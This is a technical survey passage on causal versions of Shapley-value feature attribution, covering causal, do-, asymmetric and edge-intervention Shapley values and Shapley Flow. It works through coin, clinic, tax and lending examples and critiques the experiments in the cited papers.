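v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ f(x_S, u) · P(u | do(X_S = x_S))

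The marginal value function has P(u) in place of the last factor, and the conditional one has P(u | x_S). The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same, so the scores still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

If we know the causal graph and no unmeasured variable affects two features at once, the last factor is a product with one term for each missing feature. Each term is the probability of that feature's value given its direct causes:

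P(u | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(u_j | direct causes of j)

A direct cause in S has the value we gave it. The features in S have no terms because the intervention has replaced whatever normally determines them.

Few analysts could draw such a graph. Heskes and colleagues therefore use a causal chain graph, which needs only a rough order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and states whether the features in each group are correlated because they share a common cause or because they affect one another. She then computes v(S) as follows.

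1. Set the features in S to the person's values.
2. Take the groups in causal order, and draw each group's missing features from their distribution given the values in the earlier groups.
3. If the members of a group affect one another, make this draw depend on the known members of the group as well. If they only share a common cause, ignore the known members.
4. Run the model on the completed record, repeat many times and average the outputs.

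Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season, temperature and other weather features, and S contains only temperature. The season keeps its ordinary distribution, because temperature doesn't cause it. The analyst has put the weather features in a group whose members affect one another, so she draws humidity and wind speed given the season and the chosen temperature.

### The two coins with a causal arrow

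In the two-coin example, suppose somebody tosses the first coin and then places the second to match it, so the first coin causes the second. Both coins are 1. For model A, which outputs the first coin, setting the first coin to 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Setting the second coin doesn't affect the first, so the expected output stays at 1/2. The first coin therefore adds 1/2 and the second adds nothing, whichever is set first, so their scores are 1/2 and 0.

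Model B outputs the value of the second coin. If we set the first coin to 1, the second also becomes 1, and the expected output rises to 1. Setting the second coin to 1 has the same effect. Whichever coin we set first adds 1/2 to the expected output and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4.

The scores change if we assume a different reason for the agreement.

| Why the coins agree | Model A: first, second | Model B: first, second |
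|---|---|---|
| The first causes the second | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| The second causes the first | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| A common cause sets both | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Each affects the other | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

When the two coins share a common cause, setting one does not change the other, so the scores are the marginal scores. The scores are the conditional ones when the coins influence each other.

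### Direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution in two. Suppose feature i joins the set S, and T contains the features that are still missing. The split is

direct part = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_T) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_T) | do(x_S)]
indirect part = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_T) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_T) | do(x_S)]

where do(x_S) is short for do(X_S = x_S). In the direct part, only the value of feature i changes, while the missing features keep the distribution they had. In the indirect part, that distribution also adjusts to the new value of i. The two parts add up to the whole contribution, and we can average each over all orders.

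When the first coin causes the second, the first coin's 1/4 in model B is entirely indirect, because setting the first coin to 1 changes the output only through its effect on the second coin. The second coin's 1/4 is entirely direct, because the second coin has no effect on the first.

The same split is useful for the woman the moving company refused because she couldn't lift the weight. If gender affects strength, her causal scores are −0.1 for gender and −0.3 for lifting, the same as her conditional scores. But the −0.1 is entirely indirect, so her gender counted against her only through the lifting test.

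However, the direct part differs from the marginal score. In model B, the second coin has a direct part of 1/4 and a marginal score of 1/2. In one of the two orders, we set the first coin before the second, so the second already has its value when we set it and adds nothing. The direct part therefore also depends on the causal graph, even though it excludes effects that pass through other features.

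### Two days at 13 degrees

In the linear bicycle model described earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, where x₁ is the season and x₂ the temperature. The average temperature in a season is αx₁. If season causes temperature, the causal scores are

season: αβx₁/2
temperature: βx₂ − αβx₁/2

Suppose each degree adds 100 rentals, and two days are both 3 degrees colder than the yearly average. The first day is in a season of average temperature, and the second is in a season 10 degrees colder than average. On the first day, the score is 0 for season and −300 for temperature. On the second, it is −500 for season and +200 for temperature, because the day was mild for the time of year. The marginal scores are the same on both days, 0 for season and −300 for temperature.

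Heskes and colleagues looked for this pattern in two years of rental records from Washington, D.C. They trained a model made of many decision trees on 80% of the days. The model's inputs were the number of days since January 2011, two features that together encode the date within the year, and four weather features. To compute the causal scores, they put the long-term trend first in the causal order, the season second and the weather last.

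On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperatures were 13 and 13.27 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, which was relatively low for October and high for December. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal scores attributed them to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days. Over the whole test set, the causal scores for the main seasonal feature varied much more than its marginal scores, while the opposite was true for temperature.

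The example shows that the definition works as intended on a realistic model, but not that people find such explanations more helpful. Heskes and colleagues say that user studies are still needed. Their choice to treat the two seasonal features as sharing a common cause also seems doubtful. It means that the calculation fixes one feature and draws the other without regard to it. But the two are the cosine and sine of the same date, so many of the resulting pairs don't match any day of the year.

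### Impossible inputs remain

The causal value function still requires predictions for cases that never occur. When a set contains an effect but not its cause, the calculation fixes the effect and lets the cause vary. In the clinic example, pregnancy doesn't affect sex, so the calculation still includes pregnant men when it sets pregnancy to "yes".

Model C flags pregnant patients, and model D flags patients who are both female and pregnant. For a pregnant woman, model C's causal scores are 1/8 for sex and 5/8 for pregnancy, while model D's are 3/8 each. As with the marginal scores, these differ only because model C would flag a pregnant man and model D would not.

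Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to this step for a related reason. They argue that if a feature has its value partly because of its cause, setting that value without the cause is not a coherent way to measure the feature's contribution. They call the problem causal reversal, which seems too strong, because the do-operator leaves the cause unchanged, whereas conditioning on the effect would change what we expect of the cause. Their objection is better understood as one about realism, since we learn little about how real patients come to be flagged by artificially setting a patient's pregnancy status.

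### Scores for the real outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the same formula to outcomes that no program produces. Their example is a video streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts and reported bugs each contribute to keeping customers. The company can't rerun a customer with fewer bugs, as an analyst can rerun a model. The value function becomes

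v(S) = E[R | do(X_S = x_S)]

and they call the resulting scores do-Shapley values. If the outcome happens to be a model's output, these are the causal Shapley values again. Jung and colleagues set the average outcome to zero and give four axioms:

1. **Perfect assignment:** the scores add up to E[R | do(x)], the expected outcome when all the features are set.
2. **Causal irrelevance:** a feature scores zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever other features have been set.
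3. **Causal symmetry:** two features score the same if setting either one always has the same effect on the outcome.
4. **Causal approximation:** for every set of features, the sum of their scores comes as close as possible to the expected outcome when we set them. "Close" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, as in Kernel SHAP.

They prove that only the do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, and stress that the axioms don't fix a value function in advance. But the fourth axiom comes close to assuming one, because it requires the scores to approximate E[R | do(X_S = x_S)] for every set S. The theorem therefore supports the way the method divides causal effects among features more than it supports choosing those effects over some other quantity.

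Replacing the model's output with the real outcome makes a large difference when features are effects of the outcome. In the earlier example of a model that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, the symptoms' causal Shapley values are generally not zero, but their do-Shapley values are all zero because suppressing a symptom such as fever doesn't cure the disease.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a case with a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions by correcting for noise in another feature. The suppressor received a negative causal Shapley score, which the paper calls false. The score is false as a claim about the real outcome, but it may correctly describe the model, since the output of a model that subtracts a feature falls as that feature rises.

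### Getting the values from records

Without a model to run, an analyst has to calculate the effects of interventions from observed data. An effect is identifiable if the data and the causal graph together determine it. The drug's effect in the earlier example was identifiable because the records included the patient's sex, the common cause of taking the drug and recovering. If an unmeasured variable affects both a treatment and the outcome, two causal models can fit the same records perfectly but imply different treatment effects.

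The do-Shapley values require one such effect for every set of features. Existing algorithms can check a single set, but 13 features form 8,192 sets. Jung and colleagues give a condition that covers all of them at once. It treats two variables as linked if they share an unmeasured common cause. The do-Shapley values are identifiable if no chain of these links connects a variable to anything it directly causes. The number of steps needed to check this grows with the cube of the number of features, instead of doubling with each new feature. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the values may still be identifiable in a graph that fails it.

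Two special cases are simpler. Without unmeasured common causes, the analyst can use the product formula given earlier, with E[R | x_S, u] in place of f(x_S, u). If the features don't cause one another and no unmeasured variable links them to the outcome, the formula reduces to the one that Zhao and Hastie matched to the partial dependence plot.

Identification also requires that every combination of feature values can occur, which isn't true of the two coins. To find the effect of setting the second coin to 1, we need the average outcome when the first coin is 0 and the second is 1. An analyst can run a model on that pair, but the pair never occurs, so no record shows its real outcome. Causal Shapley values therefore exist for models A and B, but do-Shapley values for a real outcome that depends on two such coins can't be calculated from records.

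Jung and colleagues propose three ways to estimate the values from a limited sample. One reweights the records, one predicts the outcome, and the third combines the two, so it converges on the right answer if either part is correct. They tested all three on simulated data from graphs with three features, using 100 to 1,000 records. The three performed similarly under good conditions. The combined method did best when they added errors to the fitted parts, and it still converged when they deliberately misspecified one part.

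They also compared the feature rankings from the combined method and from conditional Shapley values with the true ranking, which was that of the do-Shapley values. In the three graphs, the correlations were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for the combined method and −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for the conditional values. The comparison therefore shows how differently do-Shapley and conditional Shapley values can rank features, but not which is the better measure of importance.

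Later work has concentrated on making the values easier to calculate. Jung and colleagues' method needs a separate formula for each set of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) avoids deriving these formulas. It assumes that the graph is known, that the do-Shapley values are identifiable and that every combination of variable values has a positive probability. The graph may include unmeasured common causes.

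*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the graph to group sets of features into equivalence classes, which leaves fewer values to calculate. Suppose each of 13 features causes only the next one, and the last one causes the outcome. Once we have set a feature, nothing earlier in the chain matters, so the value of a set depends only on its last member. The 8,192 sets then have only 14 different values to calculate. The paper also shows that an analyst can check identifiability by looking at each feature on its own. These advances reduce the computation only for someone who already has a causal graph.

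### When nobody knows the graph

The main objection to all these methods is that the causal graph is rarely known. The four explanations for the agreement between the coins fit the same records equally well but lead to different scores. Someone could find out which explanation is right by turning one coin and watching the other. An analyst who wants to know whether poor health lowers income or low income harms health usually can't run such an experiment.

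Heskes and colleagues reduce the analyst's work by asking for a causal order among groups of features instead of every arrow in a causal graph. But the analyst must still say why the features in each group are correlated, and this choice alone can move credit from one feature to another. Cheng and colleagues don't require a graph. They need to know only that no feature is an effect of the outcome. For 13 features, that takes 13 judgements, while a complete causal order involves 78 pairs.

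Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn the graph from data using the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent, or become independent once some of the others are known. It then looks for patterns that reveal the direction of an arrow. If two unrelated variables are both linked to a third, and knowing the third makes them related, both arrows must point to the third. The algorithm leaves other links without a direction. For example, if the data contain only two variables and they are correlated, it can't determine which causes the other. Ng and colleagues also assume that no hidden variable affects the data.

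A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow in the graphs that remain possible. Ng and colleagues then calculate Wᵢ, the total effect of feature i on the real outcome, by multiplying the strengths along each path from the feature to the outcome and adding the products.

### Weighting the scores by real effects

Causal SHAP starts with the causal value function of Heskes and colleagues, computed with the learned graph. Ng and colleagues say that this prevents impossible data points. It avoids some of them, but a set that contains an effect without its cause still produces pregnant men. They then multiply each feature's causal Shapley value φᵢ by a weight and rescale the results so that they have the right total:

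γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|
final scoreᵢ = γᵢφᵢ · (f(x) − E[f(X)]) / Σ γⱼφⱼ

The reweighting changes what the scores mean, because φᵢ describes a feature's effect on the model's output, while γᵢ describes its effect on the real outcome. Suppose the first coin causes the second, and the real outcome depends only on the first. Model B reads only the second coin, so its causal scores are 1/4 and 1/4. The second coin has no effect on the real outcome, so its weight is zero. The final scores are therefore 1/2 and 0, which gives all the credit to a coin that the model doesn't read.

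This would be a serious fault in an audit. Suppose a hiring model uses gender, but gender has no effect on how well people do the job. Gender's weight is zero, so Causal SHAP assigns it no influence on the decision. The less a feature affects the real outcome, the more the method understates the model's use of it.

The rescaling causes a separate problem when scores have opposite signs. Suppose two features have causal scores of 3 and −1, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted scores are 0.6 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. Since the total should be 2, the method multiplies both by −10 and reports −6 and 8. The feature that raised the prediction now seems to have lowered it, and vice versa.

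Ng and colleagues prove that the scores are consistent before rescaling, meaning that a feature's score can't fall when its contributions to the model rise. Rescaling can break this property, although they say it is easy to see that the property survives. If the first feature's causal score had been 1 instead of 3, the total and both final scores would have been zero. Raising the feature's contribution from 1 to 3 therefore lowers its final score from 0 to −6.

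### What Causal SHAP was tested on

The first of four datasets was artificial. In it, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave scores of 5.35 for smoking, 0.26 for stress and 0 for coffee, whereas Kernel SHAP gave 3.24, 0.36 and 1.95. Ng and colleagues treated the SHAP scores computed without coffee, 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress, as the correct answer.

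They report root mean squared errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 3.9193 for Kernel SHAP, but these figures are sums of squared errors. The root mean squared errors would be about 0.09 and 1.40, which leaves the order unchanged. The standard of comparison is a larger problem. Coffee is correlated with the risk factors, so a model that has coffee as an input may well use it. A method that reports this use moves away from the "correct" answer, because that answer comes from an analysis without coffee.

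The second artificial dataset concerned heart disease. In it, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which affects both the risk of heart disease and mental health. Causal SHAP again came closest to the chosen standard, with scores of 0.24 for diet and 2.24 for sleep against 0.55 and 3.64. The comparison left out body mass index, the only direct cause of the risk. Both artificial datasets contain two unrelated causes of a common effect, the pattern that lets the PC algorithm find the direction of cause and effect. They therefore don't show how the scores change when the learned graph is wrong.

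The other two datasets were medical records, one on irritable bowel syndrome and one on colorectal cancer. Nobody knows the true graph for either, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test. They gave a random forest the features one at a time, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how well it distinguished patients with the condition from those without it. The results follow, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

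| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |

Causal SHAP came first in both columns, but its lead over the next method was less than 0.001, while results varied by about 0.02 between the five runs. Features can also score well on the test by helping the model predict, whether or not they cause the disease. These results are not evidence that the learned graph improved the explanations.

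### Explaining the program without a graph

Janzing and colleagues, who defended the marginal value function, can reply that the difficulty comes entirely from asking about the world instead of the program. Adding a graph of the world makes the description of the program depend on facts outside it. Two auditors with the same model and data could give the first coin a score of either 1/4 or 0 under model B, depending on what each believes about the coins.

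The reply is convincing when the goal is to audit the program. But Heskes and colleagues point out that scores based only on the program give no credit to root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features. Anyone who wants an explanation to include such causes has to justify the causal graph it relies on.

An analyst who isn't sure of the graph can compute the scores under each plausible one and see which conclusions hold in every case. For model B, the second coin scores between 1/4 and 1/2 under all four explanations, so it is important whichever one is used. The first coin scores either 1/4 or 0, so whether it gets any credit depends on the graph.

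## Crediting causes by their order and by their links

Causal Shapley values use a causal graph to set the values of missing features, but they still average over every order in which the features can be added. Other methods use the graph to change how credit is shared. One drops the orders in which an effect comes before its cause. Others give credit to the graph's links (its arrows), or to the part of each feature that its causes don't explain.

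### Adding causes before their effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replace the plain average over orders with a weighted one:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here v is the conditional value function, and Pᵢ is again the set of features that come before i. The weights w(π), one for each order π, are probabilities that add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, the analyst gives zero weight to every order that puts a known effect before its cause, and equal weights to the rest.

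Suppose that in the two-coin example the first coin causes the second, and both are 1. The only order that remains puts the first coin before the second. Learning the first coin raises the expected output of either model from 1/2 to 1, because the second coin always matches it, and learning the second coin then adds nothing. Under both models, the first coin therefore gets a score of 1/2 and the second gets 0, although the second is the only coin that model B reads.

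The scores break the symmetry axiom, which requires features that contribute equally to score equally. Frye and colleagues drop the axiom on purpose. They argue that, with the conditional value function, two features usually contribute equally because each determines the other exactly, as the coins do. An analyst who knows that one feature caused the other may then want to give the cause all the credit.

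The efficiency, additivity and dummy axioms still hold, because each holds within every order. But they allow a family of rules, one for each choice of weights. Frye and colleagues' claim that only their values satisfy these three axioms isn't quite true. With two features, weights of 2 and −1 give a rule that also satisfies them, so the theorem needs a further condition that rules out negative weights.

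The method can use even very incomplete causal knowledge. For a neural network that predicts high incomes from the census data, Frye and colleagues assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. They averaged the scores over many people to find how much of the network's accuracy each feature accounts for. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

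They also tried the method on a network that recognized epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When they added the steps in order of time, scores after the 25th step were about a hundred times smaller than at the start. The sum of the scores up to any step roughly matched the accuracy of a new model trained on only those steps. A low score for a late step therefore means only that the earlier steps already provide its information, not that the step contains little.

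Adding the features in a different order gives a test for discrimination. In university admissions, people may accept that gender affects the result through the choice of department, but not in other ways. Frye and colleagues call such a choice a resolving variable and add it before gender, so gender's score shows only what it contributes once the department is known. They simulated two universities that admitted far more men than women. In the first, the only reason was that more women applied to the competitive department. In the second, men also received more referrals, which the data didn't record. Gender's score was zero for the model trained on the first university's data, but not for the model trained on the second's.

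The scores depend on which variables the analyst accepts as resolving. For the woman the moving company refused because she couldn't lift the weight, adding lifting ability first gives −0.4 for lifting and 0 for gender, while adding gender first gives −0.2 for each. Which order to use depends on whether the company really needs strong workers.

### Objections to a fixed order

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change when somebody adds an arrow that has no effect. In the example of the tax office that flags returns with exactly one of two boxes ticked, suppose that people tick each box independently half the time. For a flagged return, each box has a Shapley value of 1/4. If an analyst now adds an arrow from the first box to the second with a strength of zero, the data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric scores are 0 for the first box and 1/2 for the second,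 because knowing the first box alone doesn't help to predict a flag.

Their second objection is that the method can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. If a hidden cause sets both coins, neither coin comes first, and the asymmetric scores equal the conditional scores. For model B, each coin then gets 1/4, although setting the first coin would not affect the second or the output. This problem comes from the conditional value function, so Heskes and colleagues suggest that anyone who restricts the orders should use the causal value function instead. Changing the value function makes no difference if the graph is complete, no unmeasured variable affects two features, and every cause comes before its effects in the orders. We then never know an effect without its causes, so observing the known features and setting them give the same expectation.

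They also found that asymmetric scores give most of the credit to root causes. In the linear bicycle example, the causal scores for the day that was mild for its season are −500 for season and +200 for temperature. The asymmetric scores are −1,000 and +700, because season gets credit for its whole effect on temperature instead of half. Heskes and colleagues think the asymmetric version may be preferable when events follow one another in time, because people often blame the root cause in such cases.

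The software described in *shapr* (2025) computes both kinds of score in R and Python, and needs at least a partial causal order for either.

### Giving credit to the links

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, criticize both methods. Asymmetric scores can hide the features the model reads. Causal scores divide the credit between a cause and its effects, so a feature can lose credit just because the list includes its effects. Suppose we add a third coin between the other two, so that the first coin sets the new one and the new one sets the second. Under model B, the causal scores fall from 1/4 for each of two coins to 1/6 for each of three, although the program hasn't changed.

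They solve this by scoring the links of the graph, whose last point is the model's output. They compare a person with a reference person. A link passes on the reference value of the feature it starts from until it is used, and then passes on that feature's current value.

1. Start with everything at its reference value, then give the features without causes the person's values.
2. Pick one of the outgoing links at random, pass the new value along it and update the feature it points to.
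3. Continue from that feature, following all its outgoing links in random order before going back to any earlier ones.
4. Whenever a path reaches the output, credit the change in the output to every link on that path.
5. Repeat for all the possible choices in steps 2 and 3, and average the credits.

For model B, suppose both coins are 1 and the reference is (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The new value passes from the first coin to the second and then to the output. Both links on this path score 1, and the direct link from the first coin to the output scores 0. For model A, that direct link scores 1 and the other two score 0. Unlike the asymmetric scores, the link scores therefore distinguish the two models.

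The credit entering a feature equals the credit leaving it, so adding up credit along a path counts the same credit more than once. For example, if we score each feature by its outgoing links, both coins score 1 under model B, and the total is 2 although the output rose by only 1. The total is correct only when we add up the links that cross a boundary.

A boundary divides the graph into a data side and a model side. If we draw it just before the output, only the program counts as the model. The second coin then gets 1 and the first gets 0, which are the marginal scores for this reference. If we draw it just after the first coin, the second coin becomes part of the model and the first coin gets all the credit, as in the asymmetric method. The marginal and asymmetric scores for model B differ because they correspond to different boundaries.

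Wang and colleagues show that link scores can also reproduce other methods' scores. If no feature affects another, the link scores equal SHAP's marginal scores. If the graph captures all the dependence among features, the scores of features without causes equal their asymmetric Shapley values. To get conditional scores, we add an artificial stage in which changing any one feature changes all the model's inputs to match.

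Wang and colleagues prove that only their rule satisfies four axioms. Three adapt efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom to links. The fourth, boundary consistency, requires a link to have the same score whichever boundary we use. Without it, adding detail about the inside of a model could change the credit of features further up, even though the model had not changed.

In real data, a feature's causes rarely determine it exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a noise variable for each feature, with its own link to that feature, to represent whatever the causes leave unexplained.

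The method was tested on health data from 9,932 people, with the aim of explaining the predicted risk of death for a 40-year-old relative to a 35-year-old. The marginal score for age was 0.1 and the asymmetric score was 0.16, but the conditional score was −0.26, which would suggest that being older protected this person. The conditional score was negative because the person's magnesium level was typical of somebody even older, so learning the actual age lowered the expected risk. The link scores showed that age also raised or lowered the prediction through other features, including blood pressure.

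To get these results, the researchers had to draw the whole graph, which they call an oversimplification, and estimate how each feature depends on its causes. The asymmetric method needs only a partial order. In another test, on linear models, the link scores had no error. This test adds little evidence, because a linear model's scores follow directly from the effects that the researchers used as the correct answer.

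### What a variable adds to what it inherits

If train A is late, train B has to wait for it, and train C then has to wait for B. We could measure B's contribution to C's delay by how much less late C would have been if B had been on time. But B may only have passed on A's delay. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing and four colleagues credit each variable only with what it adds itself.

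They write every variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of j, Nⱼ)

Substituting these equations into one another leaves the target, here the model's output Y, as a function of the noise terms alone. The value of a set S of variables is

v(S) = −uncertainty(Y | noise terms of S)

where the uncertainty can be, for example, the variance that remains on average once we know those noise terms. The Shapley values of this game are the intrinsic causal contributions, and they add up to the total uncertainty of Y.

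If the first coin causes the second, the second has no noise of its own, so under either model it contributes nothing and the first contributes the output's whole variance, 1/4. Putting a third coin between them doesn't change this. The contributions describe variation across all cases and are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature helped or hurt one applicant.

The researchers don't claim that this is the only valid notion of influence. Suppose three authors work on a document in turn, each adding one section. The third could also have corrected the first two sections. Her intrinsic contribution is the section she wrote, while an ordinary intervention on the final document measures everything she could have changed, including the earlier sections.

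Nobody can set a train's noise term directly, so the researchers define an intervention that leaves the equations in place. An experimenter observes the variable's causes, draws a new noise value from the usual distribution and sets the variable to the value that its equation then gives. In the clinic example, this would never produce a pregnant man, because the equation for pregnancy depends on the patient's sex.

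However, the equations are harder to learn than the graph. Suppose the records of two fair coins show no correlation. Someone may have tossed the second coin separately, in which case the first contributes nothing to it. Or someone may have set the second coin to match the first, then turned it over whenever a hidden third coin came up heads. The first coin then contributes half a bit to the second, measuring uncertainty by entropy. The records would look the same in both cases. Janzing and his colleagues compare this to encryption, where a text contributes to its encrypted version even if nobody without the key can detect a connection.

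The contributions also depend on which causes the analyst includes. If she leaves the first coin out of the graph, the second one gets all the credit, just as a reader who didn't know about the earlier authors might credit the last author with the whole document. The work is purely theoretical, with no experiments to show how much such omissions matter in practice.

### Intervening on one link at a time

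Sun and colleagues proposed a method in June 2026 that still separates inherited from added effects but explains a single prediction. Setting a feature in the ordinary way passes the new value to everything that depends on it, whereas their edge intervention sets only the value passed along one link. For example, the income equation could receive an applicant's real education while the model still receives a random person's.

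The score of a link e is

Ψ(e) = average of E[f(X) | do(links before e, and e)] − E[f(X) | do(links before e)]

where the average runs over all orders in which the links into a feature come before the links out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing links. Under model B, the link from the first coin to the second scores 1/2 and the other links score 0, so the coins score 1/2 and 0. These are the asymmetric scores again, but the link scores show that the first coin acts through the second.

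Sun and colleagues argue that intervening on whole features gives an effect credit for what it inherited from its causes. In their example, X₁ and a noise term are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and X₂ is their sum. The model outputs the larger of X₁ and X₂, which is always X₂. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 2, they report causal Shapley scores of 3/4 for X₁ and 5/4 for X₂, and edge scores of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. They conclude that their method is right to give X₁ more credit.

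These figures mix two baselines, because they start from an output of 0 but later average over random values. If we start from the average output of 1, the causal scores are 1/4 and 3/4 and the edge scores are 1/2 and 1/2. The corrected example still supports the method, because X₁ and the noise are each 1/2 above their averages and the output is their sum, so equal credit is reasonable. But the asymmetric scores are also 1/2 and 1/2.

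The two methods can differ when features have a joint effect. Sun and colleagues complain that the asymmetric method never credits a cause for working together with its effect, because the cause always comes first. In the tax-office example with the arrow of zero strength, the asymmetric scores were 0 and 1/2. The edge scores are 1/6 and 1/3, because the first box's link to the output can come after the second's. Both boxes would score 1/4 without the arrow, so it still shifts credit under the edge method, though less than under the asymmetric one.

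Of the eight methods Sun and colleagues compare, they find that only their own has all four properties they consider essential: it respects causal direction, its scores add up to the right total, it lets causes share in joint effects, and it credits each feature for its own contribution. They say Shapley Flow lacks the last property because it allows only features without causes to add anything of their own. Their criticism overlooks the noise variables that Wang and colleagues attach to each feature.

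Their experiments measured how far each method's scores were from a benchmark. The table gives the mean absolute errors for neural networks trained on artificial data, the census data and a wage dataset.

| Method | Artificial data | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge intervention | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
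| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

Edge intervention also had the smallest errors on models made of decision trees. However, the researchers built the benchmark by splitting features into copies with one outgoing link each and calculating asymmetric causal scores for the copies. Averaging over orders of these copies amounts to averaging over orders of links, so the benchmark is nearly the same rule as the one it is supposed to test. The results show that the software computes what the definition requires, but not that the definition is better than the others. The researchers also left out Shapley Flow, the closest competitor.

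### One credit decision

Suppose a lender's model gives 5 points for each year of education and 2 points for each $1,000 of income. A year of education raises income by $5,000 on average, and nothing unmeasured affects both. One applicant has 2 years more education than average and earns $16,000 more than average, so her score is 10 + 32 = 42 points above average. Her education accounts for $10,000 of her extra income, or 20 points. The other $6,000, worth 12 points, does not come from her education.

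The table uses the average applicant as the reference for Shapley Flow and scores each feature by its outgoing links. The intrinsic contributions are based on assumed standard deviations of 2 years for education and $20,000 for the part of income that education doesn't explain.

| Rule | Education | Income | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10 | 32 | How many points does the program give for each field? |
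| Causal | 20 | 22 | What does setting each feature in the world add, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric | 30 | 12 | What does education add, including its effect on income, and what does income add after that? |
| Edge intervention | 30 | 12 | What does each feature add beyond what it inherits, and through which links? |
| Shapley Flow | 30 | 32 | How many points pass through each feature on the way to the score? |
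| Intrinsic contribution | 36% | 64% | Where does the variation in scores among all applicants begin? |

Edge intervention divides education's 30 points into 10 that go directly to the score and 20 that go through income. It gives the same result as the asymmetric rule here because the model is linear. Shapley Flow gives the same two figures for education's links, but 32 for the link from income to the score, because that link carries both the 20 points from education and the 12 others.

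For this applicant, the rules disagree only about the 20 points that education added to her score by raising her income. The marginal rule assigns them to income, the asymmetric and edge rules assign them to education, the causal rule splits them, and Shapley Flow counts them at both features. Her score would fall by 32 points if the lender recorded an average income by mistake. If she instead wants to know what her extra two years of education were worth, the answer is 30 points.

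## Whether an average over feature sets can stand for a causal effect

The tax office in the earlier examples flags a return when exactly one of two boxes is ticked (an exclusive-or rule). Suppose people tick each box independently half the time, and one taxpayer has ticked only the first. Her input is (1, 0) and the output is 1. If we randomize only one of her boxes, the expected output falls from 1 to 1/2, whichever box we choose. If we start from a random return and set either box to her value, the expected output stays at 1/2. The Shapley value of each box is the average of these two effects, 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4.

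Unticking the first box changes the output by 1, and neither intervention changes it by 1/4. Because the boxes are independent, the marginal, conditional and causal value functions are equal here, so the mismatch comes from the averaging.

Now suppose a second tax office gives each return a probability of an audit:

g(x₁, x₂) = (1 + x₁ − x₂) / 2

For the same taxpayer, the output is again 1, the average output is 1/2, and each box scores 1/4. But at the second office, randomizing either box lowers the expected output by 1/4, whether or not we have randomized the other. If she changed both boxes, the second office would never audit her, but the first would still flag her. Nobody could tell from the scores which office she is dealing with.

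A Shapley value generally equals the effect of an intervention if the feature contributes the same amount to every set of features. When features interact, the contributions differ, and their average may not equal the effect of any intervention an analyst could make.

### What additivity assumes

Kumar and colleagues connect the problem to additivity, one of the axioms behind the Shapley value. The axiom suits models that are sums. Without it, an attribution rule could give zero to features that never contribute and divide the total equally among the rest, which would reveal almost nothing about a linear model. Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value reveals just as little about models that aren't sums.

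In their example, the model f multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. Unless we know every feature, the expected output is zero, so each feature scores f(x)/d whatever its value. With the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/3. The equal scores are partly justified, because setting any one feature to its mean brings the output to zero. But adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output by only 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the third doubles it.

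This is an extreme case. When a lender approved only old applicants with high incomes, an old applicant with a low income had Shapley values of −1/8 for age and 3/8 for income, so the formula can separate features that interact. Dropping additivity wouldn't help either, since Young's theorem gives the same formula without it. The example does show that one number per feature can't describe effects that depend on the other features.

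### What people want to know

Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley scores with the explanations people look for. They draw on a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley scores explain why an output differs from the average, but a loan applicant may want to know why she was refused when her neighbour was approved. The average may not even be a possible output. In the exclusive-or office, for example, the average is 1/2, but every output is 0 or 1.

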